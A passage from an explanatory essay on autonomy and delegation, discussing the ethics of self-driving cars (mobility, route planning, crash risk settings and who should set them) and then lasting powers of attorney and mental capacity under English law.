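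The freedom that comes from mobility is a reason to favour full automation. Most people who can't drive because of a disability would be poorly suited to sharing control with a car, so partial automation doesn't help them. People who can drive are free to use their travelling time for other things only if they don't have to watch the road. Santoni de Sio and Fossa add that people might choose more freely where to live if a long journey to work took less effort. Travelling time isn't always private, since Zoox's cabin cameras record throughout the ride. Passengers also can't count on sleeping undisturbed, as the Transport Topics headline *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* suggests.

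Suppose Nadia, her father and a neighbour who loves driving switch from ordinary cars to cars that can only drive themselves. Her father has already stopped using his ordinary car.

| | Deciding how to drive | Freedom through mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's father, who can't see well enough to drive | Nothing to lose | Large gain |
| Nadia, who can drive but would rather read | Loss | Some gain |
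| The neighbour, who loves driving | Loss | Possibly a loss |

The cars gain exactly the same abilities in all three cases, but the people's losses differ, whichever column we use to measure what each person has. Nadia's father loses nothing. The relation is therefore not zero-sum, since that would require each person to lose the same amount.

Nadia still faces a conflict, but it is between two parts of her own autonomy. She can't read all the way to the hospital and also decide how to treat each cyclist on the way. Adding the two together wouldn't settle what she should do, because there is no obvious common measure for an hour of reading and a few dozen small decisions about other people. She has to judge which matters more to her, and she might reasonably judge differently on a motorway and in a village.

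Fossa (2024), in *Autonomia, automazione, mediazione. Alcune note critiche sull'etica dei veicoli a guida autonoma*, describes the conflict a little too symmetrically. He argues that full automation helps people pursue their goals but reduces their control over the driving, while partial automation supports their control but hinders the pursuit of their goals. The claim about control is plausible. A warning about a cyclist in the blind spot, one of his examples, helps a considerate driver to be considerate. But lane centering doesn't stop Nadia from going anywhere she could go before. Partial automation gives her father no new freedom, but that doesn't mean it hinders him.

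A car that could drive itself but kept its steering wheel would ease the conflict for Nadia, because she could read on the motorway and drive through the village. Santoni de Sio and Fossa hope for something of this kind when they suggest that designers look beyond the SAE levels for new forms of cooperation. The steering wheel would do nothing extra for Nadia's father, and today's driverless taxis don't let passengers take over. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, and Waymo forbids passengers to touch the driving controls.

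### People who value driving

The neighbour sees driving as part of a good life as well as a means to one. Santoni de Sio and Fossa accept that many people enjoy driving and experience it as freedom, and that others distrust the technology or its data collection. Full automation could therefore reduce freedom through mobility for some of the people it is supposed to help.

How much the neighbour loses depends on whether driving remains an option. Driverless taxis take nothing from someone who keeps a car and drives it every Sunday. The loss would be real if manual driving became illegal, or so expensive to insure that few people could afford it. Even then, autonomy requires an adequate range of options rather than every option. People who would have loved to drive a steam train don't usually complain that they lack autonomy. But the neighbour might have built friendships, holidays and a good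 deal of self-respect around driving, which would make losing it worse than losing one of ten million films.

This gives the neighbour a reason to object to a ban, but not to Nadia's father having a taxi. A government might still have to weigh the two if roads worked much better without human drivers.

### A route chosen by default

The choice of route is strategic, but many people leave it to software even when they are driving. Route planners give each stretch of road a weight, usually based mainly on time, and look for the route with the lowest total. The user sees the route but often knows little about what the weights are based on.

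Such a route meets some of Danaher's three conditions of an autonomous choice better than others. Software usually helps with the first, rational planning, because it has information about traffic jams and closed roads that Nadia couldn't get on her own. But it helps only as far as its criteria for ranking routes match her reasons for choosing one. She might want to avoid a road where cameras record number plates, or a street that she finds frightening at night, and a planner that only minimizes travel time will still send her there if that's the fastest way.

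The next condition is an adequate range of options. A route planner adds to Nadia's options in an unfamiliar city, because she can set off for a hospital she has never seen. It can also narrow them by highlighting a single route, though a driver can still leave that route. A taxi passenger who dislikes the route has to refuse the ride, change the destination or get out.

A driver's independence in choosing a route depends on why the software recommends it. Suppose the motorway takes 60 minutes and the ring road, which passes a shopping centre, takes 63. The shops pay the navigation company, which secretly subtracts five minutes when ranking any route that passes them. The ring road now scores 58, so the app recommends it. Nadia drives it herself and has complete control over the car's movements, but the shops' payment has influenced her choice of road.

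If Nadia had taken a driverless taxi that chose the fastest route, she would have controlled much less, but nobody would have manipulated her. A default isn't manipulative just because somebody else set it. In one of Google's examples of its in-car assistant, the driver learns that a concert is about to start and that another route would save ten minutes. The assistant gives the driver a reason to switch and leaves the decision to them. The shopping-centre route is different because Nadia doesn't know the real reason it was recommended and would probably reject the route if she did.

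Being able to change the route is only a partial safeguard. Drivers can ask Google's assistant to avoid tolls or show alternative routes, but Nadia would need a reason to ask, and three extra minutes wouldn't make her suspicious. A taxi passenger has fewer ways to respond to a detour than a driver does. Waymo removes one old motive for detours by basing its fares on the most direct route, so it can't earn more from her by taking a longer one.

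Companies could let people set their own criteria, such as avoiding certain streets or refusing routes that advertisers have influenced. This would help, but people's preferences change with the situation. Nadia may want to avoid the frightening street on an ordinary evening but not care about it when her father is seriously ill. Besides a page of settings, passengers need a way to change the route during the trip.

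More individual choice doesn't always shorten journeys, however. Suppose 1,000 cars have to cross a town. The long road always takes 20 minutes. The short road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. If all the drivers choose the short road, they each take 20 minutes. If a central system sends half of them the long way, those drivers still take 20 minutes, but the other 500 take only 15.

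But anyone on the long road could save nearly five minutes by switching to the short one, and if they all did so, the gain would disappear. The system works only if some people accept a route that isn't the fastest available. They might well agree if they took turns and knew about the arrangement. A driver on the long road who doesn't know about it is in much the same position as Nadia outside the shopping centre, except that the routing serves a better purpose.

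### Fossa's objection

Arguments that driverless cars would give people more autonomy have so far relied a good deal on what the cars could do. Fossa (2026), in *Autonomy-Enhancing Technologies*, argues that automated driving doesn't increase people's autonomy by itself, and that those who think it does have misunderstood what is "autonomous" about the vehicles. He sees supporting people's autonomy through transport as unavoidably a social and political task.

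He had given some of the reasons in 2024. Even the most advanced car will present other obstacles to a blind person or a wheelchair user unless its designers have planned for such passengers from the start. That takes more money and effort than selling everyone the same model and calling it inclusive. Automation therefore doesn't bring the benefits by itself, and providing them may conflict with a company's other aims. Waymo's accessible vehicles, which have human drivers, are good evidence for this.

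The objection is right about the car's own abilities. A taxi can cross a city without help and still be useless to somebody who can't open its app. Political decisions matter as well, because a hospital a mile outside the service area is no easier to reach than before. Better driving wouldn't solve the problem of dependence either. Waymo reserves the right to suspend any rider "without notice and in our sole discretion". Nadia can ignore this because she has a car. If her father relied on Waymo for every trip, the company would have the sort of power over him that Danaher calls domination, even if it never suspended him. A right of appeal or a decent bus service would reduce that power.

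Fossa goes too far, though, when he writes that an automated car designed for the average customer excludes everyone else as much as a manual car does. For some people, driving is the only obstacle. Someone with epilepsy may be able to walk to the kerb, use a phone and get into a car without difficulty, yet be unable to hold a licence. An ordinary driverless taxi removes that obstacle. The same goes for many teenagers, and for blind people whose phones work properly with the app.

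A technology's dependence on other things is also a weak objection to it. A wheelchair is of limited use in a town full of steps, but it still contributes to its owner's freedom, and the steps are a reason to build ramps. Fossa himself accepts that full automation, if carefully designed for particular groups, could greatly extend their autonomy. His argument works better against the claim that these benefits will arrive on their own than against the cars themselves.

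It is still unclear whether driverless taxis are the best way to provide those benefits. Nadia's father wants to get to his check-ups without asking her for a lift. A cheap taxi with a human driver who could help him to the door might suit him better, and so might a bus that stopped at the hospital. To show that automation is the best use of the money, its supporters would have to compare it with those alternatives, not just with leaving him at home.

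## Who sets how the car shares out risk

A passenger who never touches the steering wheel could still decide beforehand how the car should behave. Under the best-known proposal of this kind, which some philosophers and lawyers support, owners would choose whom the car protects in an unavoidable crash when it can't protect everyone.

### The car as its user's moral proxy

The philosopher Jason Millar makes the case with what he calls the tunnel problem. Suppose Nadia's car is driving her along a single-lane mountain road towards a tunnel. A child runs out, trips and falls in front of the entrance, too close for the car to stop. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill Nadia.

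In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), Millar argues that this problem has no right answer for engineers to build into every car. He compares it to an end-of-life decision, which doctors generally leave to the patient. Patients decide whether to have chemotherapy for cancer, for example, or whether anyone should try to resuscitate them when they are dying. A very old driver might always give up her life for a child, while many other people might not swerve. Millar thinks both choices are reasonable.

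Writing in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), Millar calls the car a moral proxy, like someone who makes medical decisions on a patient's behalf. The car acts for whoever set which path it takes. If Google's engineers set it to protect its occupant, Nadia, it acts for Google even while it is saving her life. Millar considers this paternalistic even if Nadia would have chosen the same setting, because Google left her out of the decision. He concludes that the choice should be hers, since she risks her life and Google's engineers don't.

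He wants designers to ask users only about crashes serious enough to need their consent. The Oxford Uehiro Centre points out on its blog that he also doesn't think owners should be free to choose any "ethics package" they like.

The medical analogy supports Nadia's claim against Google, but not against the child. Patients who refuse chemotherapy risk their own lives, as Nadia does if she sets her car to hit the wall. If she sets it to hit the child, she makes an end-of-life decision for somebody else. Millar's argument is therefore a good reason to let owners sacrifice themselves, but a much weaker reason to let them sacrifice other people.

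### How an ethical knob would work

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, describe a control for making this choice. In its simplest version it has three positions:

- altruist, which protects other people before the car's occupants
- impartial, which gives every life the same importance and minimises deaths
- egoist, which protects the occupants first

In the tunnel, the altruist setting would kill Nadia and the egoist setting would kill the child. The impartial setting would need a default or a random choice, since one person dies either way. If three children had fallen, the impartial setting would sacrifice Nadia. She could change the setting between trips, perhaps because she had a child on board, but not in the half second before a crash.

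Real crashes are uncertain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial. It gives the occupant's life a weight x and the other person's life a weight 1 − x. If P is the chance that swerving kills the occupant and Q is the chance that going straight kills the other person, the car compares

x × P with (1 − x) × Q

and takes the course with the lower result.

| Weight on Nadia's life / the other person's | P | Q | Result for swerving | Result for going straight | What the car does |
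|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | Goes straight |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | Goes straight |

In the last row, the car kills someone for certain to spare Nadia a one-in-ten risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings. Higher premiums might discourage some owners, but they would let richer owners pay to shift risk onto strangers.

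Even for an "impartial" setting, a programmer has to choose a rule. Suppose going straight gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three bystanders a 60% chance. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight, because 0.9 is less than 1.8. A car that follows Derek Leben's rule, which is based on John Rawls's political philosophy, swerves to protect the person who would be worst off. Contissa and colleagues reply that people who didn't know which of the four they would be should prefer the car to go straight, since their own chance of dying would be 22.5% instead of 45%. Their reply is convincing, but an owner who turned the dial to "impartial" might not know which rule the manufacturer had used.

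The knob fits the zero-sum assumption poorly. A human driver who meets a child at the mouth of a tunnel has no time to deliberate. The knob would let Nadia make a considered choice that she never had as a driver, even though the car would do all the steering, but the child might be worse off as a result.

### The case for one compulsory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that letting owners choose how their cars share out risk would make nearly everyone less safe. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) summarises their example, in which three people travel in two cars and each is equally likely to be in either.

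Suppose one car carries two people and the other carries one, and the occupants of only one car can survive. If both cars minimise deaths, only the person travelling alone dies. If both protect their own occupants, the result depends on which car can determine it. Half the time one person dies and half the time two do, an average of 1.5 deaths. Someone equally likely to be any of the three people has a one-in-three chance of dying under the first arrangement and a one-in-two chance under the second.

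These numbers also define a two-player game. Nadia and another owner, Tom, choose their settings before they know which of them will have a passenger and whose car will determine the result. The table gives the expected deaths in each car.

| | Tom chooses impartial | Tom chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia chooses impartial | Nadia's car 0.5, Tom's car 0.5 | Nadia's car 1, Tom's car 0.25 |
| Nadia chooses selfish | Nadia's car 0.25, Tom's car 1 | Nadia's car 0.75, Tom's car 0.75 |

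The selfish setting makes Nadia's car safer whatever Tom does, and the same is true for Tom. If both choose it, expected deaths are 0.75 per car, compared with 0.5 if both choose the impartial setting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It isn't zero-sum, because total expected deaths range from 1 to 1.5.

Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should impose one setting on every car. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes the rule they propose: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

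The example depends on people not knowing which seat they will be in. Under the compulsory rule, someone who always drives alone would die in every such crash with a fuller car, but they would die in only half of them if everyone were selfish. The rule is not in every driver's interest, but most people sometimes travel with others, and everyone who walks would benefit from it because pedestrians have no dial of their own.

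### The charge of paternalism

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister objected that it would be very paternalistic for the state to prescribe the "correct" ethical choice in life-or-death situations. Bracanović agrees, because a compulsory setting would replace people's moral judgement where they might need it most. But he also opposes letting owners choose, since he expects most of them to be selfish, and cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. He prefers cars with no rules for choosing one life over another.

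A car without rules for sharing out risk still shares it out when it can't stop in time. If it brakes and stays in its lane, whoever is in the lane bears the risk. That may well be a fair default, because it doesn't single anyone out. But it is still a setting, which would be the same in every car, and somebody has to approve it.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that imposing a choice on people is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. A law that made people take their own medicine might be paternalistic, but a law that stopped them withholding a parent's medicine would not be. So people who say that a compulsory risk setting is paternalistic have already assumed that the car acts for its user. Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom the car acts for.

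### One trip and 100,000 trips

The car might act for its user, who faces one dangerous situation at a time, or for its maker or a regulator, who decides how thousands of cars behave. Thoma shows that whom the car acts for can change what it should do, even if everyone agrees that all lives matter equally.

In her example, a self-driving car is in the left lane of a British dual carriageway, approaching someone who is stumbling at the roadside. Another car, with two people in it, is coming up behind in the right lane. Suppose the first car is Nadia's. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it will kill the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. Nadia is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is

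0.003 × 1 = 0.003 if the car stays, and

0.001 × 2 = 0.002 if it changes lanes.

Engineers usually design software for the best average result, so the software would change lanes. A cautious person might stay in lane, accepting a higher chance of killing one person to rule out killing two. Thoma considers this choice neither irrational nor immoral. She compares it to a rescue service that saves one person for certain rather than take a 50% chance of saving three.

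Now suppose a regulator has to settle 100,000 cases like this at once, each independent of the others.

| | One trip | Expected deaths in 100,000 trips | Chance of more than 250 deaths in 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.3% chance of killing one | 300 | Over 99% |
| Change lanes | 0.1% chance of killing two | 200 | About 0.7% |

Even a very cautious regulator should prefer cars to change lanes, because over so many trips this is almost certain to kill fewer people, although caution is a reason to stay in lane on a single trip.

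Nadia and the regulator can both be reasonable, since they face different decisions, but the car can't follow both. If it acts for Nadia, it should stay in its lane, and about 100 more people will die over the 100,000 trips. If it acts for the regulator, it may kill two people in front of her with a manoeuvre she would never have chosen. Thoma thinks it would be unfair to hold users responsible for choices justified only from the regulator's position. She thinks it would be equally unfair to blame designers for the extra deaths if they had built the car to be as cautious as its user, and she leaves the problem open.

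But the regulator's confidence is justified only if the figures are right. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake. If the true chance of a fatal crash when changing lanes were 0.2%, about 400 people would die under the policy instead of 200, and the gap would grow with more trips. Regulators therefore need a different kind of caution, about their own estimates.

Still, the regulator has the better claim to decide in this example. Millar wanted Nadia to decide because her life was at risk, but here the only people in danger are a pedestrian and two strangers. Anyone who sometimes walks and sometimes drives would also be safer if cars changed lanes.

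### What people want for themselves and for others

Research on public attitudes to crash settings largely began with *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which reported six online surveys in the United States. In a survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, average approval of the sacrifice was only 23% when it would save a single pedestrian.

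But participants were reluctant to buy such a car. They imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. This preference for the protective car is the temptation in Gogoll and Müller's game.

Participants didn't want the government to make the setting compulsory either. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without a compulsory setting and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a rule could lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars. If self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the compulsory setting would prevent five more, a two-day delay would cancel out a year's benefit from the setting.

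These participants earned 25 cents each for imagining cars that hardly anyone had ridden in. Later studies are larger or use different questions, and their results don't all agree. By 2018 the Moral Machine, an online experiment, had collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, according to Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that the strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young. But people in the experiment chose the more acceptable outcome, not the car they would buy. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* also describes a survey in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not this gave the best result. Bracanović recommends something similar.

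The preference for self-protection persists. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a 2021 study by Liu and Liu favoured cars that protected their occupants whatever the consequences. *All things equal*, a study of experts on automated vehicles, found the same drive for self-preservation in a few of its participants. It adds that Mercedes-Benz announced it would put occupants' safety before that of other road users.

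All these surveys ask about imaginary crashes. Waymo's passengers already ride without choosing a crash setting, though they might feel differently about a car they knew would sacrifice them.

### The distance left to cyclists

Few people will face the tunnel problem, but cars divide up risk on every trip. *All things equal* mentions a Google patent for a car that positions itself within its lane to reduce its own risk. A car that moves away from a lorry on one side may move closer to a cyclist on the other.

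Suppose that on a narrow road, passing 30 centimetres further from a cyclist lowers the cyclist's chance of dying by two in ten million and raises the passenger's by one in ten million. If the car weights the passenger's risk at 0.6 and the cyclist's at 0.4, it moves over, because 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6 × 1. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it doesn't. Nobody would notice the difference on one trip, but over ten million passes, the second setting would on average lead to two more cyclist deaths and one fewer passenger death.

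Santoni de Sio and Fossa think fixing this distance in the software may restrict the user's autonomy. That complaint is fair if Nadia wants to leave more room than the car does, but less persuasive if she wants to leave less.

Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) recommends methods from industrial safety and similar fields, where people already ration benefits and distribute danger. It argues that a road user's exposure to risk should reflect vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. By these standards, the cyclist has a stronger claim to protection than Nadia, because the cyclist has no metal shell and has agreed to share the road with cars but not to whatever setting Nadia prefers.

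Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts about a harder case. A passenger will be on time for an important meeting only if the car keeps its speed, but it comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. The experts consistently put safety first, but were more flexible about the traffic rules. From their answers, the researchers derived a framework that lets a car depart from the law, within limits, when obeying it strictly would undermine more important values. They chose the experts for their knowledge of automated vehicles, so we can't tell from the study whether cyclists would agree.

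### A say for people who delegated nothing

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues distinguish moral questions from political ones. How Nadia should treat cyclists is a moral question for her. Whether owners may alter their cars' algorithms is a political question, because it concerns what a whole community should do about its shared goals. They give the example of someone who is late for a meeting and would like to pay to override some of the car's safety features. Whether anyone should be able to pay for this is a question for the whole community, even though each person would decide whether to do it.

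Santoni de Sio and Fossa describe a similar position, based on social justice. Many owners' separate choices could together regularly put elderly people, cyclists or members of an ethnic minority in more danger, though no owner intended this. On this view, the final authority should belong to a parliament or another public body that represents everyone affected.

Santoni de Sio and Fossa count having a say in such decisions as a form of personal autonomy, alongside deciding how to drive and being free to travel. They think people should be able to influence decisions beyond crashes, including whom the cars are for and whether people need them at all. They cite David Collingridge's example of a road scheme in which officials asked citizens where the road should go, but not whether they wanted one.

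Bracanović objects that a majority can vote for something wrong. That is true, and cyclists are a minority in many places, so a public decision would need limits, such as a ban on favouring people by race. But letting owners choose freely doesn't avoid the problem, since people with cars would then decide for people without them. Legislators may also avoid the subject. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Kirchmair credits Germany with leading the world in regulating such cars through its 2021 Act, but refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

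Thoma sees some merit in leaving the choice to individuals when reasonable people disagree. A public rule could allow for this by setting a minimum level of protection for others and letting owners adjust the car's setting only towards altruism. Nadia could then accept more risk to protect a child, but not impose more on the child.

She has at least authorised the car to drive her, and can stop using it if she dislikes how it behaves. The child at the tunnel and the cyclist on the narrow road gave no such authorisation and can't override a setting in somebody else's car. They, or people who speak for them, can influence that setting only if the public has a say before the car sets off.

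## Powers of attorney

Unlike the cyclist on the narrow road, someone who makes a power of attorney agrees in writing to let another person make decisions for them. The person granting the power is the donor, and the person receiving it is the attorney, who doesn't have to be a lawyer. In the language of delegation, the donor is the principal and the attorney is the agent.

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* created the lasting power of attorney, which continues after the donor loses the mental capacity to make decisions. Donors can grant one power over their property and finances and another over their health and welfare. The enduring power, which the lasting power replaced in 2007, couldn't cover health and welfare, according to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*.

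These documents are common. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports 10.6 million lasting and enduring powers on the register and nearly 1.6 million applications in one year. One person can make two, so there are probably far fewer donors than powers.

### Making and registering a lasting power

Suppose Nadia's father, whose eyesight is now poor, wants Nadia and her brother Sami to be able to manage his money. He must be at least 18 and have mental capacity when he signs the power of attorney. Official guidance, *Supporting customers who may not be able to make their own decisions*, says the power will cover only assets in England and Wales, so it wouldn't cover a flat in Spain.

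On the official form, he confirms that he has read the information about lasting powers, or had it read to him, and that he wants his attorneys' authority to continue if he loses capacity. Nadia and Sami confirm that they understand their duties. Under Schedule 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, someone other than the attorneys must then certify that he understands what he is granting and that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to make him grant it.

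The certificate covers two of Danaher's three conditions of an autonomous choice, rational ability and independence, but its reliability depends heavily on who signs it. Rose (2026) reports in *Fraudster turned will writer "should not have certified LPAs"* that the Court of Protection, which hears cases about people who may lack capacity, cancelled six lasting powers because a convicted fraudster had certified them. The certifier belonged to the Society of Will Writers. Even if nobody had pressured the donors, a fraudster's certificate was poor evidence of that.

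The document gives Nadia and Sami no authority until the Office of the Public Guardian registers it. In 2025–26 registration took 45 working days on average, against a target of 40. That time includes a compulsory four weeks for objections, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Powers of Attorney* (2025). If the children applied for registration and their father objected, the office would have to refuse unless the court found that he lacked the capacity to object.

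Parliament tightened these rules in the *Powers of Attorney Act 2023*, but the main changes were not yet in force in April 2026. They would allow only the donor to apply for registration, let the government require identity checks, and let people the donor hadn't named object through the Public Guardian. The only practical change in force lets chartered legal executives, a type of lawyer, certify copies of a power. In July 2026 the Office of the Public Guardian was still working on the legislation it needed to begin live testing of a new service.

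### Two attorneys for one house

Nadia's father still has capacity. His financial power appoints Nadia and Sami "jointly" for selling his house, which means that both must agree, and "jointly and severally" for paying his bills, which means that either can act alone. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* allows this mixture. If he hadn't specified, they would have had to act jointly in everything. Once the power is on the register, these people can make these decisions:

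| Decision | Father | Nadia alone | Sami alone | Nadia and Sami together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay his gas bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sell his house | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Agree to an operation on his eyes | Yes | No | No | No |

The children can't agree to the operation because they have only a financial power. Even with a health power they couldn't agree to it yet, since attorneys can use one only if the donor lacks capacity for the decision or they reasonably believe he does. The children can use the financial power straight away, with his permission, unless he has restricted it. This difference is sensible, because a man who has trouble reading his bank statements may be glad to have his daughter pay a bill, but if he can say whether he wants an operation, his doctors should ask him.

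The father's column is the same as it would have been before he signed. Three people now have authority to pay the gas bill instead of one, so his children have gained authority without his losing any. But he has given up some security, because Nadia could pay a bill that he meant to dispute, and he might not find out until the money had gone. He can tell her to stop, or he can revoke the power, but either takes longer than a driver's override.

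Under joint authority, neither child can sell the house alone, and either can prevent the other from selling it. This protects their father if one of them is greedy or careless, but it makes the arrangement fragile. If Sami died after their father had lost the capacity to sell, and the document named no replacement for Sami, Nadia could keep paying the bills but couldn't sell the house. She couldn't appoint a replacement herself, because attorneys can't choose their own substitutes or successors, so she would have to apply to the court.

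### Duties, revocation and abuse

Attorneys must act in the donor's best interests, keep to any conditions in the document and stay within the limits set by the Act. Nadia could use her father's money for a birthday present for a relative or a donation to a charity he supported, if the amount was reasonable given his means, but she couldn't give herself the money for a new car. Under a health power, she could refuse life-sustaining treatment for him only if he had expressly given her that authority. She could restrain him only if he lacked capacity in the matter, she reasonably believed restraint was necessary to prevent harm to him, and it was in proportion to the danger.

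The donor can revoke a power of attorney while he has the capacity to do so. An attorney's appointment also ends automatically if the attorney dies or loses capacity. Divorce ends the appointment of a husband or wife unless the document provides otherwise. Bankruptcy disqualifies an attorney from handling the donor's money but not from making decisions about the donor's health.

Once a donor has lost the capacity to revoke a power of attorney, he depends on other people to notice a problem and on the court to act. The Office of the Public Guardian describes a case in which a local authority raised concerns that attorneys were neglecting a donor and misusing the donor's money by making large gifts. The office found that the donor was in debt and had suffered significant injuries. The court revoked both of the donor's powers of attorney and appointed someone else in the attorneys' place.

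Help can be slow. The office received 13,183 concerns in 2025–26 and accepted 3,645 for investigation. Investigations took an average of 198 working days, more than nine months, against a target of 70. Of the investigations it closed, 13% led to court action and 82% needed nothing further because the office had resolved the problem or found no evidence of one.

That is roughly one concern for every 800 powers on the register. This ratio isn't a rate of abuse, because the register includes powers that nobody is using yet, some of the concerns are about people the court appointed, and the donors most at risk may be the least able to complain.

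Ending a power also does not necessarily undo what the attorneys did with it. If Nadia and Sami sold the house and the power later turned out never to have been valid, a buyer who did not know about the defect would normally keep the house.

### Capacity for one decision at a time

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, Nadia's father has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time, not in general. He lacks it if an impairment of his mind or brain leaves him unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate his decision. Retaining the information for a short time can be enough.

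The law presumes that a person can make their own decisions. Anyone who disagrees must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and then show that the person probably can't. An unwise decision, such as spending a month's pension on a train set, doesn't prove incapacity.

Each decision is judged separately because some require much more understanding than others. To pay his gas bill, a man needs to know that he has used some gas and owes £90 for it. To sell his house, he needs some idea of what it is worth, where he would live afterwards, and how hard it would be to buy it back. Suppose dementia has left him able to handle the bill but not the sale. If a doctor had to make one judgment covering all his decisions, the man would either lose control of the bill for no good reason or be left free to sell his house for a tenth of its value.

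His abilities may also vary with time. The Act covers temporary impairments, and he might be confused by an infection on Monday but clear-headed by Friday. Attorneys and others acting for him have to consider whether he is likely to regain capacity for a decision, and when. If he is likely to regain it by Friday and the sale can wait until then, there is good reason to delay it.

His legal autonomy is therefore non-binary, even though he either can or cannot make each particular decision. On the same morning he might be able to choose his lunch, pay the gas bill and revoke Sami's appointment, but not sell the house. Revocation is a separate decision, and he may fully understand that he no longer trusts Sami.

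However, somebody who falls just short of understanding the house sale loses the final decision on it as completely as somebody in a coma. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring attorneys to encourage the donor to take part in the decision as fully as possible. He may then have a lot of influence or very little, depending on the attorneys.

### Decisions nobody may take for another person

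Nobody can use the Act to vote on his behalf, or to consent for him to marriage, a civil partnership, sex or the placing of a child for adoption. Nobody can use it to give the consents required by the laws on fertility treatment. Attorneys also can't consent for him to psychiatric treatment that the Mental Health Act regulates, or to medical treatment he has refused in a valid advance decision.

If he loses the capacity to marry, his children don't gain the power to marry him to someone. He loses an option that nobody else gains, which also couldn't happen if the relation were zero-sum.

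Protecting people from attorneys who might abuse these powers can't be the only reason for the exclusions, because an attorney with power over a house can also do a great deal of harm. Some choices also lose their point when another person makes them. A gas bill is settled no matter who pays it, but if Nadia voted for her father, even for the party he had supported all his life, she would in effect have two votes.

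### Ordinary powers, irrevocable powers and guardianship

An ordinary power of attorney, an older and simpler document, would let Nadia sell her father's car while he was abroad. According to a government answer on Parallel Parliament, ordinary powers last for a defined period, often serve commercial purposes, and do not need the Public Guardian's involvement. They end if the donor loses capacity.

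The reason for this rule is that Nadia's father can check what she is doing and stop her only while he has capacity. After that, an ordinary power would leave her with nobody to answer to. But the rule also takes away his chosen helper when he most needs one. A lasting power solves this by replacing his supervision with a certificate, a register, legal duties and a court. The slow investigations suggest that these safeguards work less well than a donor checking his own bank statements.

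Under the Powers of Attorney Act 1971, a power can be irrevocable if it secures an interest of the attorney's or an obligation owed to the attorney. Suppose Nadia's father borrows £50,000 and gives the lender an irrevocable power to sell a field of his if he doesn't repay. Until he has repaid the loan, he can't revoke the power without the lender's consent, and it survives his loss of capacity and even his death. The lender would be unlikely to accept a revocable power, because Nadia's father could cancel it the day before the payment was due. He agreed to this arrangement, perhaps on good terms, but the lender will use the power mainly for its own benefit, so this is delegation only in a weak sense.

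If he loses capacity without having made a lasting power, a court may have to appoint someone to make decisions for him, an arrangement many countries call guardianship. The nearest equivalent in England and Wales is deputyship, in which the Court of Protection appoints a deputy. The court is supposed to prefer making a single decision itself to appointing a deputy. If it does appoint one, it should keep the deputy's powers as limited in scope and duration as is reasonably practicable. There were 64,456 deputyships at the end of March 2026.

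| Arrangement | Who chooses the agent | Usable while the person has capacity | Usable after capacity is lost | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power | Donor | Yes | No | Donor |
| Irrevocable power given as security | Donor, usually as part of a deal | Yes | Yes | Donor only with the attorney's consent, until the debt is paid |
| Lasting power over finances | Donor | Yes, unless the donor restricts it | Yes | Donor while able to, then the court |
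| Lasting power over health | Donor | No | Yes | Donor while able to, then the court |
| Deputyship | Court | No | Yes | Court |

The court might well appoint Nadia as her father's deputy. She would then pay the same bills from the same account as she would have as his attorney, and she would have to follow the same principles. She would also have to send in annual reports, and her father's money would pay for the supervision. In some ways a deputyship protects him better than a power of attorney. But although Nadia would control the money in either case, under a deputyship he would not have chosen her or set the terms, and he couldn't dismiss her.

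### Best interests, known wishes and supported decisions

Suppose the father's dementia gets worse. He has fallen twice at home and can no longer weigh up where to live. Nadia and Sami now have a health power as well. He used to say he would rather die in his own kitchen than live in a care home.

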